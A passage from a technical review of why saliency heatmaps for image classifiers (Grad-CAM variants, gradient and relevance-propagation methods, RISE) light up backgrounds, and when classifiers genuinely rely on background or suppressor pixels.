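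In the proof, the channel weights are averages of random numbers from the upper half, so they are as likely to be negative as positive, and they are unrelated to the activations in the lower half. Before the ReLU, the score of a disconnected cell is therefore positive about half the time and averages zero. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which leaves a positive average. Because this average comes from random noise, we can infer little from the theorem about a network in which training has given the weights meaningful values. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their random initial weights during training, but they also tested a trained network.

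For this they modified VGG16, a version of VGG whose convolutional layers feed into three fully connected layers. They removed the last pooling step, which left the final feature maps with 14 by 14 cells, and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the lower nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. The five remaining rows still depend on most of the image, because each cell responds to an area much larger than itself. Only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The modified network classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights, so it was still a realistic classifier.

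The test images put something tempting in the unused strip. Each of the 100 images in STACK-MIX joins the upper part of one animal photograph to the lower part of another photograph of the same species. The 100 images in STACK-GEN come from an image generator and show one animal on top of another of its kind, cropped so that one of them lies mostly in the strip. STACK-GEN avoids the visible seam of the joined photographs. For each heatmap $M$, Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed

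$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{p \in \text{strip}} M_p^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{p} M_p^2}}.$$

The correct value is zero. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average derivative | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of positive derivatives, adjusted by higher-order ones | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | average derivative, counting active cells more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
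| ScoreCAM | class score when the map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | fall in class score without the map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | weights tuned to give a masked image a high class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | strongest common pattern in the maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | separate derivative for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ScoreCAM and AblationCAM use no derivatives, yet they still assign score to the strip. The problem is therefore the use of one weight for a whole activation map, regardless of how a method computes that weight. EigenCAM, which ignores the target class, did worst.

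A uniform heatmap would score 49, because the measure takes a square root and $\sqrt{54/224}$ is about 0.49. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the squared score, so most of its heatmap was in the part of the image that the network could use. The test images were deliberately hard, with an animal of the right species in the strip. They show that the error persists after training, but not how much false score to expect in an ordinary photograph.

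HiResCAM's result is perfect because a disconnected cell has a derivative of zero in any network. Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not apply here, since this network has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM gave zero to all nine disconnected rows of cells, and after enlargement its heatmaps were blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image. But the network could use everything down to row 170, so over a third of the image could affect the logit but never light up, however important it was. The measure $\mu$ counts only false score in the strip, so it does not capture this omission.

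### Why average pooling prevents the error

Many networks, including ResNets and DenseNets in their usual form, average each feature map and pass the averages to one linear layer, much like the network for which Zhou and colleagues designed CAM. The derivative is then the same at every cell of a map, so averaging it introduces no error and the channel weight is correct everywhere. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that, at the last convolutional layer of such networks, HiResCAM also gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM, apart from a constant factor that rescaling removes.

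The two-cell example cannot arise here, because the network cannot count the top cell and ignore the bottom one. If the logit were twice the average activation, it would be 4, both derivatives would be 1, and the scores of 1 and 3 would be the true contributions. A bright cell on the background would then have raised the logit. This is also why Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from their networks to compare the methods. The protection depends on intact pooling, so it was lost in DiFull, where Rao and colleagues used separate classifiers. The error can also return if Grad-CAM is applied to an earlier layer, where the derivatives vary from cell to cell.

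Comparisons on real networks fit this account. *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) tested four methods on a ResNet-50 and on smaller MobileNetV3 networks. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGradCAM gave very similar results, and Grad-CAM++ was generally worse. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) found identical overlap scores for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on ImageNet photographs at all three thresholds tested.

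Zhang and Günther also studied face recognition networks, which do not pool and so keep a separate weight for each position in the final feature maps. These networks turn a face into a list of numbers and compare it with the list for another face. To test a heatmap, Zhang and Günther deleted the highest-scoring pixels from one of the two faces in steps and recorded how quickly recognition accuracy fell. They also added the pixels back and recorded how quickly it recovered. With the deepest network and faces in glasses, accuracy in the recovery test averaged 77.9% over the steps with pixels ranked by Grad-CAM, and 90.1% with pixels ranked by an element-wise version of Grad-CAM. The element-wise version did better on both tests in all 24 combinations of network and type of face photograph, though sometimes only by a few hundredths of a point. No one had masked these networks, so the averaging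 error matters in systems that people use.

The layer after the feature maps therefore shows whether a Grad-CAM heatmap is exposed to this error. If that layer averages each map over all its cells, a bright patch of background must have another cause.

### Cells that respond to a wide area of the image

One such explanation is that an enlarged class activation map shows each cell's score on the pixels beneath it, as if those pixels alone had produced it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that this is an assumption. The pixels beneath a cell are usually only a small part of those that influenced it. A cell's receptive field is all the pixels that can influence it.

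Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ cells wide and moves them $s_l$ cells at a time, the receptive field of a cell in the last of $L$ layers is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

pixels wide. Two layers with filters three cells wide, moved one cell at a time, give a receptive field of 5 pixels. If the first layer moves its filters two cells at a time, the width becomes 7. Deep networks repeat this many times. The receptive field of a final cell is 212 pixels wide in VGG16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,027 in ResNet-101, although neighbouring cells are only 32 pixels apart in all three. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, every final cell of ResNet-50 can respond to every pixel.

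A bright cell over the grass may therefore be activated by the horse's legs beside it. The cell's score is then correct, because the cell did raise the logit, but the heatmap displays that score over the wrong pixels. A cell over the horse can also carry evidence from the grass, so that a network that uses the background appears to use the animal. HiResCAM corrects neither error, because it weights each cell correctly but then enlarges the grid in the same way as Grad-CAM.

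The size of a receptive field overstates the problem, because pixels near its centre have much more influence than pixels near its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting routes through the network. For a single row of pixels and three layers of filters, each three cells wide with all weights equal to one, the seven pixels in the receptive field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the output cell. With more layers, the pattern approaches a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. The area with noticeable influence, called the effective receptive field, therefore takes up a shrinking fraction of the full field.

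That fraction can still be much larger than a cell. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label every part of a street scene, with final cells 16 pixels apart and a full receptive field 505 pixels wide. The effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards, over nine times the spacing of the cells. These figures suggest that a score in a class activation map usually comes from the area around its cell, but that this area can easily include both an object and its surroundings.

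Zhang and Günther tested the link between cells and pixels on individual images. Their method, FAME, changes a photograph's pixels in small steps, following the gradient, until the activations of one chosen cell approach zero. They treat the pixels that changed most as the ones that influenced the cell. In a photograph of a bear, some final cells of ResNet-101 depended on a compact part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and the background.

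The results for faces are more troubling because they show displacement as well as spread. In the shallowest network, each cell depended mainly on the region beneath it. In two deeper networks, cells in the top row of the grid depended on pixels in the middle of the face. A bell curve centred on each cell would not fit this pattern. Heatmaps of such networks could highlight the forehead when the evidence came from the nose.

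Zhang and Günther conclude that class activation maps are unreliable because these results falsify the assumption behind them, that cells respond only to the pixels beneath them. The falsification is well supported, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute that assumption. Whether the maps are unreliable depends on how often and how far the evidence moves, and they show example images but report no statistic for either. Also, FAME finds the pixels that would silence a cell if changed, and these may not be the pixels that activated it.

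### Enlarging the grid

Even if every cell responded only to the pixels beneath it, enlarging the map would still spread some of the score beyond them. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells' scores. A pixel halfway between the centre of a cell with a score of 4 and the centre of a neighbour with a score of 0 receives a score of 2. HiResCAM's heatmaps for the masked network show this effect at the edge of the blank area. Each cell covers 16 pixel rows, so the five connected rows of cells end at pixel row 80, but the heatmap goes dark only at row 89 because interpolation spreads the score eight pixels into a row of cells that scored zero.

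One proposed remedy, from *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020), replaces bilinear interpolation with a bell curve for each cell, as wide as the cell's effective receptive field. The resulting map shows more accurately where the evidence could have come from. However, it is likely to put more of the score outside a small object, so it may do worse on a location measure. It also cannot correct the displacement that Zhang and Günther found in face networks, because each curve is centred on its cell.

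*FeatUp* (2024) instead enlarges the feature maps before computing the class activation map. A separately trained component increases their resolution from 14 by 14 cells to 224 by 224, to separate small objects that the coarse grid blurs together.

FAME can also avoid the grid by changing pixels to lower the target logit and using the size of the changes as the heatmap. Zhang and Günther compared it with Grad-CAM by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the damage to the network's performance, with higher scores meaning more damage. With 10% of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27. At 30% the scores were 1.15 and 1.04, and at 50% Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 2.26 against 2.17. Working directly on pixels helped most in finding the few most important ones. But it did not keep the background dark. Zhang and Günther report that steps beyond about 300 mainly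 added score to the background, and their standard setting is 500 steps.

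## How gradients, relevance propagation and random masks spread scores to the background

FAME, input gradients and relevance propagation all work directly on pixels, so the score they put on the background must come from something other than a coarse grid. Heatmaps from input gradients and relevance propagation often have speckles all over the picture.

### Background features that stay active

Kim and colleagues trace the speckles to units that respond to the background and stay active even though they barely affect the decision. On the way back, each ReLU acts as a gate that lets the gradient through only if the unit was active. If unit $i$ in layer $l$ has activation $a_i^{(l)}$ and receives the gradient $R_i^{(l+1)}$ from above, it passes down

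$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}\big[a_i^{(l)} > 0\big]\, R_i^{(l+1)}.$$

A patch of grass can therefore have a non-zero gradient only if every layer has at least one active unit that responds to it. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary networks do not switch these units off, so some gradient reaches the grass.

This gradient may start small. In Inception V4, a deep network trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues followed the gradient back layer by layer and saw weak background values near the output grow as they approached the input pixels. They call the growth exponential, because each layer multiplies the gradient by another set of weights. If each layer scaled up background values 1.5 times as much as object values, a background value that started at 1% of the object's would reach about 58% of it after ten layers. The evidence for this growth is a set of example images, so we don't know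 how typical it is.

Their first experiment tested whether a gradient heatmap can highlight pixels that carry no information. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values and trained a network on these images. Test accuracy barely changed, but the gradient was not zero on the patch. They checked only the patch's inner 8 by 8 pixels, because the first layer's filters are three pixels wide and mix the patch's edge with the real picture.

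Kim and colleagues are only partly right to call such heatmaps untruthful, because the gradient is an exact derivative, so changing the patch would move the logit a little. The experiment shows that a network can remain sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the class.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues erased activations in 100 outlined images and averaged the results over 50 random orders of erasing. They found that active background units mattered less to the decision than active units on the object. Their hypothesis also requires filters to keep background features about as readily as object features. To support this, they relied on looking at feature maps, and they left measuring it to future work.

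### Truthful noise, discontinuous gradients and saturation

One earlier explanation for noisy gradients is that the scattered pixels really are crucial to the decision. The corner patch is evidence against this as a general explanation, but Kim and colleagues accept that some of the noise may still be informative.

Another explanation is that the background scores come from the kinks in ReLU. These make the logit a piecewise linear function of the pixels, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Two almost identical photographs can then have quite different gradients. SmoothGrad, a popular remedy, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image to even out these jumps.

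A logit saturates when it levels off once there is enough evidence. If more mane no longer raises the "horse" logit, the gradient on the mane is zero, however much the mane contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of heatmap methods and their failures, links saturation to missing features. But saturation can also make the background look worse, because when the object is dark, rescaling brightens the weak scores that remain.

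Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the role of the kinks directly. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of ReLU, where a parameter $\beta$ sets the sharpness and a very large $\beta$ gives ordinary ReLU. They measured how grainy each gradient heatmap was by its expected frequency,

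$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the heatmap's power at spatial frequency $\omega$. Fine speckles have high frequencies and so raise the value. On three image collections, with ten training runs for each setting of the data, expected frequency rose on average as the kinks became sharper.

This supports the second explanation, but Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the graininess reflects the network's own reliance on fine detail, which partly revives the idea that the noise is truthful. On their account, SmoothGrad's heatmap is cleaner because it explains a smoother function than the one the network computes. But their measure doesn't record location. It counts fine detail on a horse's coat the same as fine detail on the grass, so the result doesn't show how much of the noise is background leakage.

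### Evidence from other training images

A region can also get a high score because of what was there in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST to study this. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a line pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

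The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradient heatmaps of both a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. In half of the training images, the digit appeared where the null block is here, so the network had to learn to respond to strokes in that position. The gradient measures how a small change to the input would affect the output, so it picks up this sensitivity even when no digit is present. In a control dataset where the digit was always at the top, the null block contained the same lines, but the heatmaps no longer highlighted it.

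The control is evidence against Kim and colleagues' hypothesis as a complete explanation. Lines in the null block can activate edge filters in both datasets, but the block is bright only if digits sometimes appear there. Kim and colleagues' corner patch also never contained useful evidence, yet its gradient was not zero. This is compatible with the control, because a gradient can be non-zero and still too weak to stand out.

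Shah and colleagues also prove that feature leakage can occur in a simplified case. Suppose an image has $d$ blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, while the others contain only weak noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient on block $j$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_j \mathcal{L}\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for } j \le d/2,\\ 0 & \text{for } j > d/2, \end{cases}$$

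where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. With ten blocks, the heatmap gives the same score to all five places where the signal could have been, and doesn't show which one contains it. Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern in a trained network with 10,000 hidden units.

In ordinary photographs, too, objects appear in different places. A network trained to recognise a horse anywhere in the image may be sensitive to horse-like changes on an empty patch of grass. Shah and colleagues tested gradients on real images by retraining some networks on only the highest-scoring pixels and others on only the lowest-scoring ones, then comparing their accuracy. Standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet were more accurate with the lowest-scoring pixels whenever less than 40% of the image was kept. Feature leakage might explain this, but the test cannot rule out other causes.

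When the networks were trained adversarially, on images with small alterations chosen to cause as much error as possible, the BlockMNIST heatmaps highlighted only the digit, and the highest-scoring pixels in real images became the more useful ones. Shah and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that a network sensitive to strokes in the null block is easy to fool by adding faint strokes there, so adversarial training discourages that sensitivity.

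This remedy replaces the network instead of correcting the original network's heatmap, and it can reduce accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a collection of ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, it concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels, raising an index of sparsity from 0.49 to 0.68, but this index doesn't measure whether those pixels are on the object. Adversarial training also made the heatmaps change more for a given change in the logits. Blurring the feature maps inside the network reduced this instability clearly on ImageNette but hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

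### Removing weak signals at every layer

Kim and colleagues' own remedy, RectGrad, leaves the network unchanged and alters the backward pass. A unit passes its gradient down only if its activation times that gradient exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}\big[a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau\big]\, R_i^{(l+1)}.$$

Suppose four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0, and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. Their products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit can pass its gradient down, RectGrad selects the second, which contributes most to the logit. Selecting by activation alone would pick the first, and selecting by gradient alone would pick the fourth, which contributes nothing.

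In most of their experiments, Kim and colleagues set the threshold at the 98th percentile of each layer's products. Applying the threshold at each layer stops weak background values before they can grow, which thresholding the finished heatmap cannot do. RectGrad and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference image, both gave low scores to the random corner patch, while the other methods gave it non-trivial scores.

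Kim and colleagues also blanked the pixels that each method ranked lowest, retrained the network and measured the accuracy it lost. The loss, on a scale where lower is better, was 0.338 for RectGrad, 0.444 for a random ranking and 0.446 for the plain gradient. RectGrad was much better at finding pixels the network didn't need, and the plain gradient was no better than a random ranking.

The amount of background RectGrad shows depends heavily on the threshold. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept flowers and grass in the heatmap, which Kim and colleagues thought might help the network recognise the butterfly. Above the 95th percentile, mainly the spots on the wings remained. A high threshold can therefore remove context that the network uses, along with noise.

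### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the class

RectGrad with a threshold of zero is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. Guided backpropagation is an older method that passes a gradient down only if the gradient is positive and the unit is active. Its heatmaps are much cleaner than those from plain gradients, but *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that this cleanliness has little to do with the network's decision.

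Guided backpropagation provably produces an approximate copy of the input image in a network with one convolutional layer, many filters and random weights. A filter is active only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the pixel values of the patch beneath it. Guided backpropagation adds up many such filters with positive multipliers, which cancels their differences and leaves a copy of the patch. The plain gradient uses negative multipliers as often as positive ones, so the copy cancels too, leaving only noise.

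In a trained network the recovery is partial. Early filters respond mainly to edges, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background, so mostly the object's outline remains. Nie and colleagues found that this filtering is nearly the same for every class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching to another class's logit changed guided backpropagation heatmaps far less than it changed plain gradient heatmaps. A tiny alteration to a panda image that made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat, also left the guided backpropagation heatmap almost unchanged. A heatmap with little background leakage therefore does not necessarily explain the target class.

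Relevance propagation can have the same problem. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested a common variant that, in all layers but the first, counts only positive weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

For each image, one heatmap was made for each of the network's top three classes and another for ten classes chosen at random from its top hundred. On AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, the heatmaps for a given image were almost identical across classes.

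Gu and colleagues attribute this to the forward pass, which determines where relevance can flow. Only active ReLU units can receive relevance, and in max-pooling layers, only the cell with the largest activation in each block can. The image determines which units and cells these are, so relevance follows the same routes for "zebra" as for "elephant". Gu and colleagues addressed this by subtracting a second heatmap.

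The fixed routes cannot be the whole cause, because the plain gradient follows them too and still changes with the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explicitly reject Gu and colleagues' explanation and blame the repeated mixing of positive numbers. Take two classes whose relevance starts on different units, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let each layer mix it by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

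After one layer, the two classes have $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After three, they have $(0.504, 0.496)$ and $(0.496, 0.504)$, so their heatmaps would be nearly identical. If the two values of 0.4 were negative, the classes would still be far apart after three layers, at $(0.504, -0.496)$ and $(-0.496, 0.504)$. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, multiplying by more and more non-negative matrices brings every starting vector closer to the same direction.

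Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors on 200 images and measured how similar the results became. Nearly all the methods that modify backpropagation reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the original relevance rule of Bach and colleagues, both of which let positive and negative contributions interact. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction from DeepLIFT, its results converged too.

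RectGrad was among the methods that failed. Kim and colleagues had concluded that it is sensitive to the class because its heatmaps often changed when a small alteration to the image changed the prediction. But such an alteration also changes which units are active, and that alone could change the heatmap. Sixt and colleagues tested class sensitivity better by keeping the image fixed and changing the later weights or the explained logit.

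Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and positive-only relevance propagation all make heatmaps look more like the input image because they drop negative terms. In VGG16, the heatmaps became more similar to the image as more layers used a rule that drops these terms. This explanation extends Nie and colleagues' account beyond guided backpropagation.

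Zheng and colleagues also dispute the idea that the later layers have no influence. Replacing those layers' weights with random values left the heatmaps largely intact, but deleting most of the weights destroyed much of the heatmaps' content, so the methods are sensitive to some changes. This may not contradict Sixt and colleagues' theorem, which excludes some cases with zero or orthogonal columns. Deleting most of a layer's weights could produce such cases.

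These findings suggest that matching scores in two heatmaps may not reflect a shared response. Grass may have the same score in the "horse" and "cow" heatmaps because it raises both logits, or because the propagation rule has erased the difference between the classes. Subtracting the heatmaps would remove the grass in both cases, but we could learn something about the network from the cancelled score only in the first.

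### Neutral areas and random masks

Random masking avoids backpropagation, but it can't isolate a pixel's effect. If a patch of sky is often visible together with the dog, the dog's effect on the model's output raises the sky's score in RISE. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, calls this saliency misattribution.

The size of the effect follows from the RISE formula. Suppose each region is visible with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1 when the dog is visible and 0 otherwise. With unlimited masks, the scores are

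$$S(\text{dog}) = 1, \qquad S(\text{sky}) = p.$$

The sky gets half the dog's score if $p$ is 0.5 and 90% of it if $p$ is 0.9. Likewise, in a demonstration by Sakowicz, the gap between relevant and irrelevant regions shrank as more of the image stayed visible. Adding masks reduces the random differences between neutral areas, but under the formula their average score remains. Sakowicz's claim that misattribution diminishes as the number of masks approaches infinity is therefore true only of the random differences.

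If all neutral areas have this same score and nothing scores lower, rescaling turns them black. A second object can prevent this by scoring lower. In Sakowicz's example, the picture also contains a cat, which takes probability away from "dog" because the classifier's outputs must sum to one. If the probability of "dog" is 0.5 when both animals are visible, then with $p = 0.5$ the dog scores 0.75, neutral areas 0.375 and the cat 0.25. After rescaling, the cat is black and the neutral areas appear at 25% of full brightness. With $p = 0.9$, they appear at 45%, even though they have no effect on the classifier.

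With a limited number of masks, chance also makes some neutral areas brighter than others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this instability as a typical failure of RISE. Sakowicz found that grids with more than 12 cells per side gave noisy heatmaps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Larger cells need fewer masks to give a stable heatmap, but they spread the object's score over more of its surroundings.

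## When the model really uses the background

Some of the bright background in a heatmap correctly shows that the classifier relies on an object's surroundings, and is not an artifact of the saliency method.

Classifiers learn to use the background because training rewards anything that helps predict the label, whether or not it lies on the object. Suppose rails appear in 90% of the photographs labelled "train" and in 5% of the others. The presence of rails then multiplies the odds of "train" by 18. A classifier that treats rails as independent evidence should raise the "train" logit by ln 18, or about 2.9, relative to the alternatives. The test photographs usually come from the same collection, so rails are just as useful there, and high test accuracy does not reveal that the classifier depends on them.

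In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to mark the parts of an image that a VGG-16 classifier needs, and compared its masks with heatmaps from several other methods. In a photograph of a train, every method marked the tracks. Stalder and colleagues thought it obvious that the classifier had learned to use the tracks, since most training photographs of trains show them. They are probably right, although they did not remove the tracks to check.

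A photograph of a boat was harder to interpret. Grad-CAM assigned all the importance to the water, the iGOS++ method assigned most of it to the boat, and the new network marked parts of both. Water is a plausible cue for "boat", but VGG-16 has fully connected layers, which expose Grad-CAM to the averaging error. The heatmaps alone therefore can't show whether the classifier used the water.

### Measuring reliance without a heatmap

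A more direct approach is to alter the background and see how the output changes. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for this purpose called RIVAL10, with about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as ship, bird and truck. Annotators outlined the object in each photograph and attributes such as wings and wheels. The researchers froze the weights of a range of pretrained networks and trained a new final layer on the ten classes. All the networks classified more than 90% of the test images correctly.

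Moayeri and colleagues then added random noise to the pixels of either the object or the background, at seven strengths. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so RFS can fairly compare networks that differ in how well they handle noise. A network that scores 60% with noisy objects and 80% with noisy backgrounds has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A network that scores 68% and 72% has the same average but an RFS of only about 0.07, because noise in the background lowers its accuracy almost as much as noise on the object.

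RFS varied widely across networks. It was lowest in adversarially trained ResNets, far below ordinary ResNets. Contrastive training, in which a network learns to match related images, or images with their captions, also tended to lower it. The class mattered too. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship.

Moayeri and colleagues kept the Grad-CAM heatmap pixels that scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and computed the intersection over union of this region with the object's area. The average overlap was similar across networks whose RFS differed greatly. Four other measures of alignment did not consistently separate the networks either, and the adversarially trained ResNets aligned well with the object despite their low RFS. Choosing a network by its heatmaps could therefore mean choosing one that is unusually sensitive to the background. Shah and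 colleagues had found that adversarial training makes gradient heatmaps cleaner, but a cleaner heatmap evidently doesn't guarantee that the network relies less on the background.

Wide receptive fields may be part of the reason, since they can make Grad-CAM highlight the ship when the evidence came from the water. Noise sensitivity may also overstate reliance on the background, because noise can activate filters that a clean background would not. But Moayeri and colleagues also painted the backgrounds grey, and the adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

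The heatmaps were still useful for finding suspicious images. The researchers subtracted the average score on the background from the average score on the object, then sorted the photographs by the result. Among the images with the smallest differences, they found heatmaps that highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. This is a good way to find images where a network may be using the background, but not to measure how much the network depends on it.

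### Background reliance in recent models

Recent models have much more training data, but they still use the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images with text. Placing the object on a plain or noisy background reduced accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object removed, six representative models still ranked its class first for 13.3% of the images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

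About a quarter of the wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class. Bersch and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the weight vectors that ten classifiers use for each class in their final layer. They also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the background's original class became less similar to the object's. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar ones. A minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, showed the opposite trend.

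Models that answer questions about images also rely on background. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked the model whether the object was there. They then asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. To get a reliance score, they subtracted the error rate on the second question from the error rate on the first, so that a model that answers yes to everything would not appear to rely on context. Models with higher scores also reported more absent objects in unedited photographs, so the score is unlikely to reflect only a reaction to the editing.

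Surroundings can also make recognition worse. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the scene raised the object recognition accuracy of LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, from 62% to 71%. A second model, InternVL, did better with the scene. Some classifiers don't use the background. For one set of almond images in *ICONIC-444* (2026), replacing the background with plain blue left accuracy about the same, while covering the almonds reduced it to around 14%. If a heatmap for that classifier were bright on the background, the cause would probably be an error in the heatmap method.

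### Background pixels that cancel noise

A classifier can depend heavily on a background pixel that has no relationship with the class. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

Consider a classifier with only two pixels. The object pixel $x_1$ depends on whether there is a horse ($z = 1$) or not ($z = -1$), and also on the strength of the light $d$. The background pixel $x_2$ records only the light:

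$$x_1 = z + 2d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The light is equally likely to be weak or strong with and without a horse.

| Photograph | Light $d$ | Object pixel $x_1$ | Background pixel $x_2$ | $x_1 - 2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, weak light | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, strong light | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| No horse, weak light | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| No horse, strong light | 3 | 5 | 3 | −1 |

The object pixel alone is an unreliable sign of a horse, because it is brighter without a horse in strong light than with one in weak light. The background pixel alone carries no information about the horse. But subtracting twice the background pixel from the object pixel cancels the effect of the lighting and gives the right answer every time. The best weights are therefore 1 for the object pixel and −2 for the background pixel, so a gradient heatmap of absolute values shows the background pixel twice as bright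 as the object pixel.

The weight can be much larger still. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general rule. If the class signal enters the object pixel with strength $a_1$, and the light enters the two pixels with strengths $d_1$ and $d_2$, the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{a_1}, \qquad w_2 = -\frac{d_1}{a_1 d_2}.$$

If the background pixel recorded the light a tenth as strongly, with $d_2 = 0.1$, its weight would be −20. The more weakly the pixel records the noise, the more the classifier has to amplify the pixel's value.

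Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised this problem for brain recordings, where a sensor might pick up only the heartbeat that contaminates another sensor. In one of their examples, the first channel correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second at only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

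The proposed remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the horse example, the output equals $z$, so the covariance is 1 for the object pixel and 0 for the background pixel, which correctly shows which pixel carries information about horses. The calculation requires a collection of images as well as the model. In this form it applies only to linear models, though researchers have since extended the idea to some non-linear ones.

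Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular explanation methods do in a similar two-input problem. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and the best classifier's weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

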